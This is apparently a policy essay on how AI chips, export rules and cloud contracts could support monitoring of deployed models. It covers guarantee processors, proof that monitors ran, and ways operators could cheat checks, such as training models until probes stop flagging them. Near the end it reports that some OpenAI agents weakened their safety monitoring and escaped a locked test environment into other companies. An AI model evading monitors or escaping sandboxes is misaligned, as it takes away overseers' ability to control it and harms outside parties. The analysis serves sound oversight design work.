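| A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 4,992 | 2.0 TB/s | 600 GB/s |
| A800 (80 GB) | 312 | 4,992 | 2.0 TB/s | 400 GB/s |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s |

The 2023 export rule did not limit memory bandwidth, and the H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100. It can therefore generate answers slightly faster in many cases, although it has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic throughput. In the roofline model, arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth limits the H20 above 37 operations per byte, compared with 295 for the H100.

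The export rule's limit on arithmetic also affected how fast oversight workloads run on the H20. A linear probe would run about as well on an H20 as on an H100. But a text monitor with 8 billion weights would need at least 0.44 seconds to read a 4,096-token transcript on an H20, compared with 0.07 seconds on an H100, and replays would slow down by a similar factor. Reading transcripts takes a lot of arithmetic, so the limit slows it down, though BIS presumably didn't intend this.

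In December 2024, BIS then restricted sales of separate HBM stacks with more than 2 GB/s of bandwidth per square millimetre. The rule left out memory already packaged with a processor, so the H20 was unaffected. In April 2025, the government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip with similar memory or link bandwidth. According to press reports of letters to chipmakers, the memory limit was 1,400 GB/s. That August, Reuters reported that NVIDIA was preparing another chip for China, the RTX6000D, with a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s.

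In January 2026, BIS agreed to consider licences case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. This covers NVIDIA's H200, which has a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. A newer rule deals with Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that since 19 November, overseas data centres have needed a licence to supply China-based firms with more than 12 million points of processing performance. If those points are TPP, the limit is about 760 H100s.

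Chipmakers design chips to meet the specific numerical limits in export rules. The A800, the H20 and the RTX6000D each came in just under a limit and kept almost everything the rule didn't cover. Chipmakers would probably respond the same way to a rule that required chips to support oversight. For example, if the rule required a certain speed for exporting activations, they would provide it whether or not any inference engine could use it.

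### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require a feature to help find smuggled chips. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach it and two other export bills to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The defence bill has passed every year for more than half a century, but this one is not yet law and its wording could still change.

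The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 doesn't require new hardware. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, who is not a lawyer, quotes the bill's definition of a chip security mechanism, which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as a periodic inspection. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect. That wording favours tools that already exist. Rehman adds that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise a smuggler can move the chips before inspectors arrive.

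The toughest option is a ping. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures how long this takes. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so

distance ≤ 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

A reply within one millisecond therefore shows that the chip is no more than 100 km away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make it arrive early without stealing the chip's key. Real networks also add delays. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country the chip is in.

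The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says NVIDIA's staff told him privately that they could of course meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment.

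NVIDIA has since partly settled the question itself. On 30 November, it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers prove which chips they have and where those chips are. The tool dates from 2025 and covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It relies on server readings and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement.

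NVIDIA's export compliance push is a shift from its past opposition to tighter controls, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). NVIDIA announced the push a day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced questions in Congress. Later that week, Huang told senators, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

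Location checks show that the US government and the largest chipmaker will accept a reporting requirement when they care enough about the problem, and that they will probably choose software first. The checks provide no information about the model on the chip.

### Backdoors and kill switches

NVIDIA objects to governance through hardware mainly on security grounds. In August 2025, soon after Chinese regulators questioned the company about supposed backdoors in the H20, its chief security officer, David Reber, published the blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* Reber argued that any built-in way to control a chip remotely is a weakness that hackers or hostile governments could exploit. One of his examples was the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while letting officials listen in. Researchers found flaws in it, and it never caught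 on. Reber accepted software that helps people find or wipe a lost phone, because the owner chooses to use it.

The Chip Security Act arguably requires much less than Reber feared. The requirement Rehman quotes is to verify whether someone has diverted a chip, not to switch it off. Three security companies have also told Congress that reliable checks would speed up export approvals and increase sales, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of an NBC report. All three develop location technology and admit that they would benefit.

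Petrie and Aarne propose a more ambitious design called flexHEG. The hardware would be open source, and outsiders could check that each device works as described. Updates would need approval from several parties named in advance, so no single company or government could secretly add a new function.

Reber's objection is weak against a location ping, which reveals little and can't control the chip. It is much stronger against the operating licences that CNAS proposes, because a chip that stops when its licence expires effectively has a kill switch. The objection also applies to some oversight features, such as a port that lets an outside device read activations. That port would expose users' conversations, which are worth far more to a spy than a chip's location.

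Fleet Intelligence only partly fits Reber's distinction. The customer runs the software, but a cloud company outside the United States will no longer be able to refuse it.

### Years for hardware, months for software

NVIDIA confirmed that it was selling the A800 about a month after the October 2022 rule. It could move that fast because it only had to limit a chip it already made. Adding something new takes years. Petrie and Aarne estimate the time for a feature built into the accelerator as follows:

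- 1 to 4 years to add it to all the leading chip designs;
- 2.7 to 3.9 years after the new chips launch before the old ones stop being useful for frontier AI.

The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the manufacturers start work. If they started now, the change would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034. The estimate for the design work is rough, partly because NVIDIA doesn't publish its schedules. The estimate for replacing old chips comes from data on NVIDIA's sales and assumes the world's stock of computing power keeps growing fast. If growth slows, old chips will stay useful for longer.

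Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large data centres by 2027. By their estimate, though, it would not be finished before the end of 2028, even if manufacturers had started when the paper came out in April 2025. They therefore also looked at add-on devices for existing servers. For instance, one server design has eight storage-drive slots per tray, and a guarantee processor might go in an empty one. Such a device would be ready sooner, but an operator could remove it more easily.

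A company that wants to monitor its own models benefits from the first new server it installs, so the delay matters less to it than to a regulator. A regulator that suspects a company of cheating has to wait much longer to benefit, because the company could run the forbidden work on its old chips.

Firmware and software are the fastest options. Chips with secure start-up accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, while software needs only the operator's permission. SGLang's developers released their version of Thinking Machines Lab's batch-invariant kernels within weeks of the originals. A one-year deadline like the one in the Chip Security Act is realistic for software, and perhaps for firmware, but not for a new circuit in every chip.

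AI methods can also change several times before a new circuit is in wide use. During 2025, Anthropic went from monitoring only with text classifiers to testing a system that starts with a probe. A chip designed around the older system would still have been in development.

Chip companies have misjudged future workloads before, in ordinary inference. About ten years ago, Cerebras and Groq designed chips to keep everything in fast on-chip memory. Language models soon outgrew that memory, and Ma and Patterson report that both companies later had to add external DRAM. A circuit for one kind of probe would carry a similar risk. Since a new chip takes years to arrive, it is safer to request more memory or a programmable way to copy out any layer's activations, which monitors not yet invented could also use.

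## Ways to require chips and clouds to support oversight

No major AI law appears to require chips or clouds to support interpretability or monitoring. The European Union's AI Act probably comes closest. Article 12 requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and companies must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. Neither article requires anything of hardware, and a company could probably meet the logging duty with ordinary software that doesn't read a model's activations. In the United States, the Chip Security Act would only help establish where chips are. Narrower duties may exist in other countries or in the details of US chip rules.

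### What the proposals contain

Some proposals go further than the laws. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that countries could agree to use a certain amount of compute to supervise each deployed model, because competitors might otherwise cut back on supervision to gain an advantage. Each party could choose its own method, as long as it used the agreed amount. This is the closest existing proposal to a hardware requirement for oversight, but it is only a few sentences long and doesn't specify the amount.

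Petrie and colleagues note that flexHEG, the sealed chip with a guarantee processor, could also verify that a particular automated oversight mechanism had monitored a deployed model. They don't work out the hardware requirements, such as how much memory the monitor would need or which activations it would have to read.

Other plans for verification hardware leave out live monitoring. An essay from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposes a three-year public research programme costing about $30 million. The proposed uses for the hardware include private evaluations, limits on training compute, location checks and protection against stolen weights. The essay also describes a hope that a chip could prove a model had received safety training, but it doesn't mention probes or monitors on live traffic. Safety researchers tend to treat verification hardware and monitoring separately.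 They want hardware to show who is running what, where and how much, and they want monitors that are hard to evade, but they rarely ask whether the hardware should support the monitors.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative may soon fill this gap. It has set up a laboratory to turn ideas about AI governance into hardware designs, and oversight is one of its stated aims. It planned to release its first design profile in late 2026.

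The 2026 proposals to slow AI development don't fill the gap either. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call for a globally coordinated way to pause development. In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The letter doesn't include a specification for chips.

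In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed more specific rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They include outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. These are mainly duties for companies, but hardware could help enforce the wait. An inspector would need to know which model was doing research inside the company, and a signed hash of the weights on each chip could show this. Limits on training compute alone would not reveal a violation, because a model that helps with research is doing inference.

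### Five possible requirements

Governments could turn these ideas into rules in several ways. The costs and delays below are rough estimates.

| Requirement | Who has to act | How to check it | Cost | Delay | Easiest way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard interface for exporting activations | Developers of inference engines; makers of unusual chips | Compare the exported data with a replay | A few percent while in use | Months on GPUs | Pass the test, then turn it off |
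| Reserved memory, bandwidth or compute | Cloud providers and AI developers | Usage records and test loads | 5% of arithmetic; often much more for memory | Months | Run a useless monitor |
| Proof that an approved monitor ran | AI developers | Signed records and planted test prompts | A few percent | Months to a year or so | Ignore the alarms |
| Monitor on a guarantee processor | Chipmakers or makers of add-on devices | Inspect the devices | About 0.5% of arithmetic, plus the enclosure | About 4 to 8 years if built in | Keep activations off the path it can see |
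| Conditions in public or cloud contracts | Companies that want the contract | Acceptance tests and audits | Passed on to the buyer | One contract cycle | Offer a special version to that buyer |

The cost column can be compared with Petrie and Aarne's guess that AI developers would normally accept a 1–2% increase in costs, 5% if they needed it to satisfy regulations, and 20% if there were strong support at the highest level.

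### A standard way to export activations

A rule of this kind would mostly apply to software. GPUs can already copy out any activation, but it is hard to get the inference engine to do this without slowing down. The rule could require every engine used for large models to offer capture points that keep working when the engine uses CUDA graphs. The engine would have to label each exported activation with its layer, request and token position, and report any data it dropped. Chipmakers would have to act only where software can't add a way to export activations later, as with chips that have a model's weights built into their circuits.

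An auditor could check compliance by sending a set of prompts through the server, replaying them on another machine and comparing the activations, allowing for small rounding differences. The auditor should run the test on a busy server with the operator's normal settings, because an interface that works only in a slow debugging mode is no use for monitoring. DMI-Lib's overhead of about 6% under moderate load is a little over Petrie and Aarne's level for regulated costs, though capturing fewer layers would reduce the overhead.

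A standard could require a method that researchers later abandon. If a standard had required companies to export attention scores a few years ago, they might now be exporting terabytes of data that few monitors use. A standard that named the residual stream could also fail if a new type of model didn't have one. It would be safer to require that the operator can export any intermediate result the model's program computes, up to a certain data rate.

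Security is a more serious problem, because activations can reveal a model's weights. Suppose an attacker captures the vectors that go into a weight matrix W and the vectors that come out. With the inputs as the columns of a matrix X and the outputs as the columns of Y,

Y = WX, so W = YX⁻¹,

as long as X is square and its columns are independent. Llama 405B's vectors have 16,384 entries, so an attacker would need 16,384 tokens, or four conversations of 4,096 tokens, to solve for a matrix that takes these vectors as input. Rounding makes the answer approximate, but more tokens would improve it. The residual stream alone gives away less, because each layer applies nonlinear steps between one reading and the next. Even so, an attacker could use it to train a good imitation of the model.

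An attacker who controlled the server could also send the model's weights out through the port. The danger depends heavily on the port's speed. A port fast enough for Llama 405B's full residual stream at 10,000 tokens per second, or 41 GB/s, could carry all 810 GB of weights in 20 seconds. A port just fast enough for one layer's activations would take about 41 minutes, and one just fast enough for a single 4-byte probe score per token would take 234 days.

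The rule should therefore treat access inside the protected system differently from export. A probe inside the system can read all the data required, while the hardware or a separate gateway limits outgoing data to the rate needed to send scores. Researchers who need full activations could also work inside the system.

A company could fully meet the requirement without ever running a probe, and the same objection applies to any rule about capacity. An interface would still be useful because it would let an auditor or incident investigator start work immediately, but regulators who want routine monitoring would have to require that separately.

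### Reserved capacity

Aarne and Petrie's spending rule would be a form of reserve. If a government required operators to set aside 5% of their arithmetic, memory and link bandwidth for oversight, in line with Aarne and Petrie's level for regulated costs, the effect would be very different for each resource.

A 5% reserve would provide ample arithmetic for oversight. On a system running Llama 405B, it would allow about 40 billion operations per token, enough for either a text monitor with 20 billion weights or a million-feature SAE at one layer. Linear probes would use almost none of it. An operator could also use the reserve to replay about 5% of all traffic.

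Five percent of a Rubin's PCIe bandwidth is about 6.5 GB/s. With that much each, three chips could export the full residual stream at up to about 4,700 tokens per second, or half the layers at nearly twice that speed. That would be plenty on most servers, because few monitors need every layer.

Reserving 5% of memory could reduce an operator's capacity to serve users by much more than 5%. On a server with four Rubins, the reserve is 58 GB. The model needs 810 GB, so the reserve takes 17% of the 342 GB left for conversations. The server could then hold about 135 conversations of 4,096 tokens instead of about 160. With three chips, the reserve takes 43 of the 54 GB left, or 80%. A flat percentage of memory would therefore reduce some operators' capacity by close to Petrie and Aarne's 20% level and make other set-ups unworkable. A better rule would set the reserve as a share of the memory left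 after loading the model, although operators could respond by filling that memory with something else.

Requiring chipmakers to add memory instead would avoid the loss but make the chips more capable. If the same server had an extra 58 GB and its owner ignored the oversight duty, the server could hold 27 more conversations. Larger memory also helps with training. The increase is small compared with the normal growth between chip generations, so it isn't a strong reason to reject the idea. But a rule requiring extra memory should include a way to check how operators use it.

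The larger problem is that the rule rewards using compute, whether or not the oversight works. Anthropic's first classifiers would meet a 5% minimum, but its stronger system from December 2025, which uses perhaps 0.8% of compute, would not. An operator could also cheat by running a large text monitor and never looking at the results, or by counting a spam or brand-safety filter as oversight.

The advantage of a rule that sets how much compute goes to supervision is that the parties don't have to agree on a method. Rival countries may refuse to share their monitors or to accept each other's, but they could still compare how much compute each devoted to supervision. A national regulator can ask companies how their monitors work, so a minimum standard of performance would be better there. The standard could require companies to monitor all traffic and catch a certain share of test attacks, and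 let them decide how much compute to use.

Reserved capacity makes more sense as a standby for emergencies. If a company discovered that a model had been sabotaging its users' work, it might suddenly need to replay weeks of conversations or load large SAEs beside the model. A cloud contract could guarantee that the company could reclaim 5% of its chips from other work within a day. The operator could sell that capacity at a discount until it was needed, so the guarantee would cost much less than leaving 5% of the chips idle.

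### Proof that an approved monitor ran

A government could instead require companies to prove that they use their monitors. The report from Petrie and colleagues describes a general approach in which guarantee processors would sign a receipt for each piece of work and combine the receipts into broader claims that reveal fewer details. Existing confidential computing could support a weaker version by attesting that a server runs an approved monitor and an engine that can't skip it. The system could also sign a daily summary of the number of answers, the number of alarms and the hash of the served model. An auditor would then compare the summaries with the total capacity of the company's chips to look for unmonitored models running elsewhere.

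Petrie and colleagues call this kind of comparison compute accounting. If the declared work adds up to nearly everything the chips could have done, little room remains for undeclared work. The method is less precise for inference, because chips are often partly idle. A company that reported 60% use could hide a lot of undeclared work in the other 40% unless the hardware also recorded idle time.

The auditor can test the whole chain by sending prompts through ordinary customer accounts. If a company skipped the monitor on 10% of requests, the auditor could send 44 prompts that the monitor reliably catches and have a 99% chance of detecting at least one skipped request. This works only if the company can't recognize the test accounts.

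The strongest argument against requiring approved monitors is that interpretability can't yet verify a model's inner workings to outsiders, according to the June 2025 United Nations brief. This rules out a treaty under which one country accepts another's SAE readings as proof that a model is honest. But proving that a monitor ran only requires verifying a procedure, and the same brief lists compliance with safety evaluation and mitigation protocols among the things that parties can verify now or in the near future. A regulator could accept such a proof while remaining unsure how much the monitor catches.

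Approval could also hold monitoring back. If it took a year, a company might keep using an old monitor after attackers had learned to get around it. This risk would be smaller if the approved monitor were a minimum, so that companies could add newer ones without asking, and if approvals expired after, say, a year. Similarly, Petrie and Aarne suggest updating the software that classifies a chip's work from time to time and running the new version on old records, so that cheats can never be sure they have escaped. A company that keeps transcripts could also run updated monitors on old ones.

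The simplest way for a company to cheat would be to ignore the alarms, and no hardware can prevent that. But the daily summary would show how many alarms there were, and the auditor could ask what the company did about a random sample of them. A subtler method is to train the served model until the approved probe stops flagging it, which could teach the model to represent harmful plans in a form the probe doesn't detect. To guard against this, an auditor could keep a second probe secret and run it on replays. A large disagreement between the two probes would be a warning sign.

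Confidential mode and a cascade like Anthropic's would together reduce throughput by roughly 2–8%. The proof would be more convincing on rented servers than in a company's own data centre, where regulators would also need inspections.

### Monitors on a guarantee processor

A guarantee processor could run the monitor itself, on hardware that the operator doesn't control. Aarne and Petrie suggest using it to run relatively simple detectors that block dangerous biological data. Petrie and Aarne also consider running a language model on secure local hardware to review a chip's logs for disguised work. In principle, such a model could also review conversations.

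Petrie and Aarne chose their ideal size for the processor, 1/192 of a Blackwell GPU, so that it could recompute the work of one of the GPU's 192 main processing blocks. Suppose it has the same share of whatever chip it guards. Beside Llama 405B, if the processor and the accelerator are equally busy, the processor can spend

810 billion ÷ 192 ≈ 4.2 billion operations per token.

The table shows how much of this budget different monitors would use.

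| Monitor beside Llama 405B | Operations per token | Share of the processor's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer | 33 thousand | 0.0008% |
| Linear probe, all 126 layers | 4.1 million | 0.1% |
| SAE encoder, 16,000 features, one layer | 0.52 billion | 12% |
| Text monitor, 2.1 billion weights | 4.2 billion | 100% |
| Text monitor, 8 billion weights | 16 billion | 380% |
| SAE encoder, 1 million features, one layer | 33 billion | 780% |

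The processor could run about a thousand linear probes on every layer, a small SAE, or a text monitor with about 2 billion weights. A monitor that size is large enough to be useful, since it is more than twice the size of the guard model ToxicChat-T5. If the processor read only a random quarter of the conversations, it could run a monitor with 8 billion weights.

The assumption that both chips are equally busy is probably too strict. When three Rubin chips generate answers at a total of 1,000 tokens per second, they use only about 7% of their peak arithmetic. Their guarantee processors, at half their own peak, could run a text monitor with about 16 billion weights.

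Memory would limit the text monitor sooner. A monitor with 2.1 billion weights takes up 4.2 GB at 16-bit precision, plus a KV cache for each open conversation. Llama 405B needs at least 14 milliseconds per decode step on three Rubins. To check every token as it appears, the guarantee processor would have to read all 4.2 GB in that time, which requires 300 GB/s of bandwidth. If the processor instead checked the answer in blocks of 100 tokens before the server released them, 3 GB/s would be enough.

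A chip that meets these numbers would be fairly powerful. For a Rubin, 1/192 of the peak is about 21 trillion operations per second. Petrie and Aarne note that existing security processors could do a minimal version of the job, but those are generally tiny by comparison. A simple core that managed 1 billion operations per second could run three single-layer probes at 10,000 tokens per second, but no useful text monitor. A larger processor can run better monitors but is harder for outsiders to audit, and ease of auditing was the main reason for having a separate processor.

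Getting the data to the processor is the harder part. An interlock in the network card would receive none of Llama 405B's residual stream, because the model fits in one server. If a model were split in half between two servers, the interlock would receive the residual stream from only one layer, and the operator would choose which one. The problem is worse in newer systems, such as a Vera Rubin rack, whose 72 GPUs exchange data over NVLink without using the network card. Together they have about 20.7 TB of high-bandwidth memory, enough for a model with several trillion weights.

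The processor could get closer to the activations in other ways, each with its own drawback:

- **Cores already on the GPU.** NVIDIA's chips reportedly contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose cores, and one of them can reach everything on the GPU, including memory. A firmware update might turn them into guarantee processors, but the design is secret, so outsiders would have to trust NVIDIA.
- **Processors in the memory.** Memory makers are developing high-bandwidth memory with built-in processors. These could read weights and activations directly, and all leading accelerators need such memory. The processor would still need the inference engine's map to find the right values.
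- **The server's management module.** On some servers this is a plug-in card that operators can replace easily. It isn't on the main path for data, so an operator could more easily feed it false readings.

A text monitor avoids most of this trouble because it needs only the tokens that enter and leave the model. All of them would pass through an interlock on the accelerator's only connection to the outside. The interlock would still have to match tokens to conversations, but it could check the matches by testing whether the resulting text makes sense.

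Aarne and Petrie point out that malicious intent isn't a property of the computation, which limits any monitor inside the chip. A request to find security holes in a program looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them, and the chip can't identify the user. The processor should therefore have limited powers. At the 0.05% rate in Anthropic's December 2025 test, a server handling 20 requests per second would raise about 860 alarms a day. Shutting down the accelerator after each alarm would make it useless, but withholding a single answer or just recording the alarm would cause little disruption.

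The best reason to put monitors on separate hardware is that AI agents may interfere with them. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their safety monitoring. In July, according to Axios, the company had revealed that its agents escaped from a locked test environment and broke into at least two other companies. An agent with full control of a server could switch off a monitor running on it as ordinary software, but couldn't easily change a guarantee processor that accepts only updates signed by several parties.

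But a company could get much of this protection without special hardware by sending each conversation to a monitor on a separate server, with different passwords and no way for the agent to log in. That would take months, while a guarantee processor built into the accelerator would take years to reach most of the chips in use. The company would still control the separate server, so a guarantee processor is worth waiting for mainly when the company or country under inspection may not be honest.

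Opinions differ on whether such hardware is feasible. The United Nations brief reports that some estimates for verification between states are two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others hold that it is impossible. It adds that simpler devices attached to existing servers, such as sealed power meters, can't attest to anything inside the computation. The Institute for Progress thinks $30 million would be enough for a prototype tested under realistic conditions, after which industry would take over. It also argues that companies won't build the technology on their own, because no single company combines the skills, resources and incentive.

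### Public procurement and cloud contracts

Governments can also use their buying power, which doesn't require a new law. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that US agencies prefer more interpretable AI systems, especially for national security work. An agency comparing bids would mark down systems that are poorly understood.

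According to the memo itself, this requires ranking systems by how interpretable they are, and such a ranking is hard to define. The memo suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology could start developing standard measures, but says this may be premature. If agencies used a weak measure, sellers would optimize for it. For example, a score based on how many SAE features people can label would reward companies for publishing large sets of labelled features, whether or not those features helped anyone find a fault.

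A contract can avoid the ranking by asking for specific capabilities. An agency could require the seller to

- capture activations from any layer of the model on request, on the same servers that handle the agency's work;
- keep the exact weights, software versions and transcripts needed for a replay for a fixed period;
- run at least one monitor that the agency has tested, and report its alarms;
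- let an approved auditor run probes inside the protected system.

All of this is possible with existing chips. The agency could test each item before paying and repeat the test without warning during the contract. Sellers would pass on the cost, but most of these items cost money only when the agency uses them. The main continuing expenses would be the monitor and the storage.

Petrie and colleagues recommend a similar route for hardware security. The US government could add tamper protection and attestation to FedRAMP, its security standards for cloud services, or require them in chips for high-security work. They note that some of these features, such as tamper protection for AI chips, don't yet have suitable standards. They also wanted to tie such features to the US export framework of January 2025, but in May the government announced that it would scrap the framework. Rules that depend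 on one administration's export policy can be withdrawn before a chip designed to meet them is ready.

A seller could create a special version for the government and leave its other services unchanged, which would limit the benefit but not remove it. Once an engine supports capture without a large slowdown, the seller can turn it on for other customers at little cost, and some may ask for it. Monitors and audits, by contrast, cost money for each customer.

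Cloud providers could put similar terms in their contracts with AI developers, such as requiring an attested monitor on any model above a certain size. Providers would be reluctant to go first, because developers could move to a competitor. NVIDIA's tracking requirement for overseas clouds suggests that a supplier with few rivals can impose terms its customers might not choose, at least under pressure from a government. But a company can refuse such terms if it doesn't need the other party. No cloud provider could impose them on Google, which has its own data centres, and a public agency could do so only for the services it buys.
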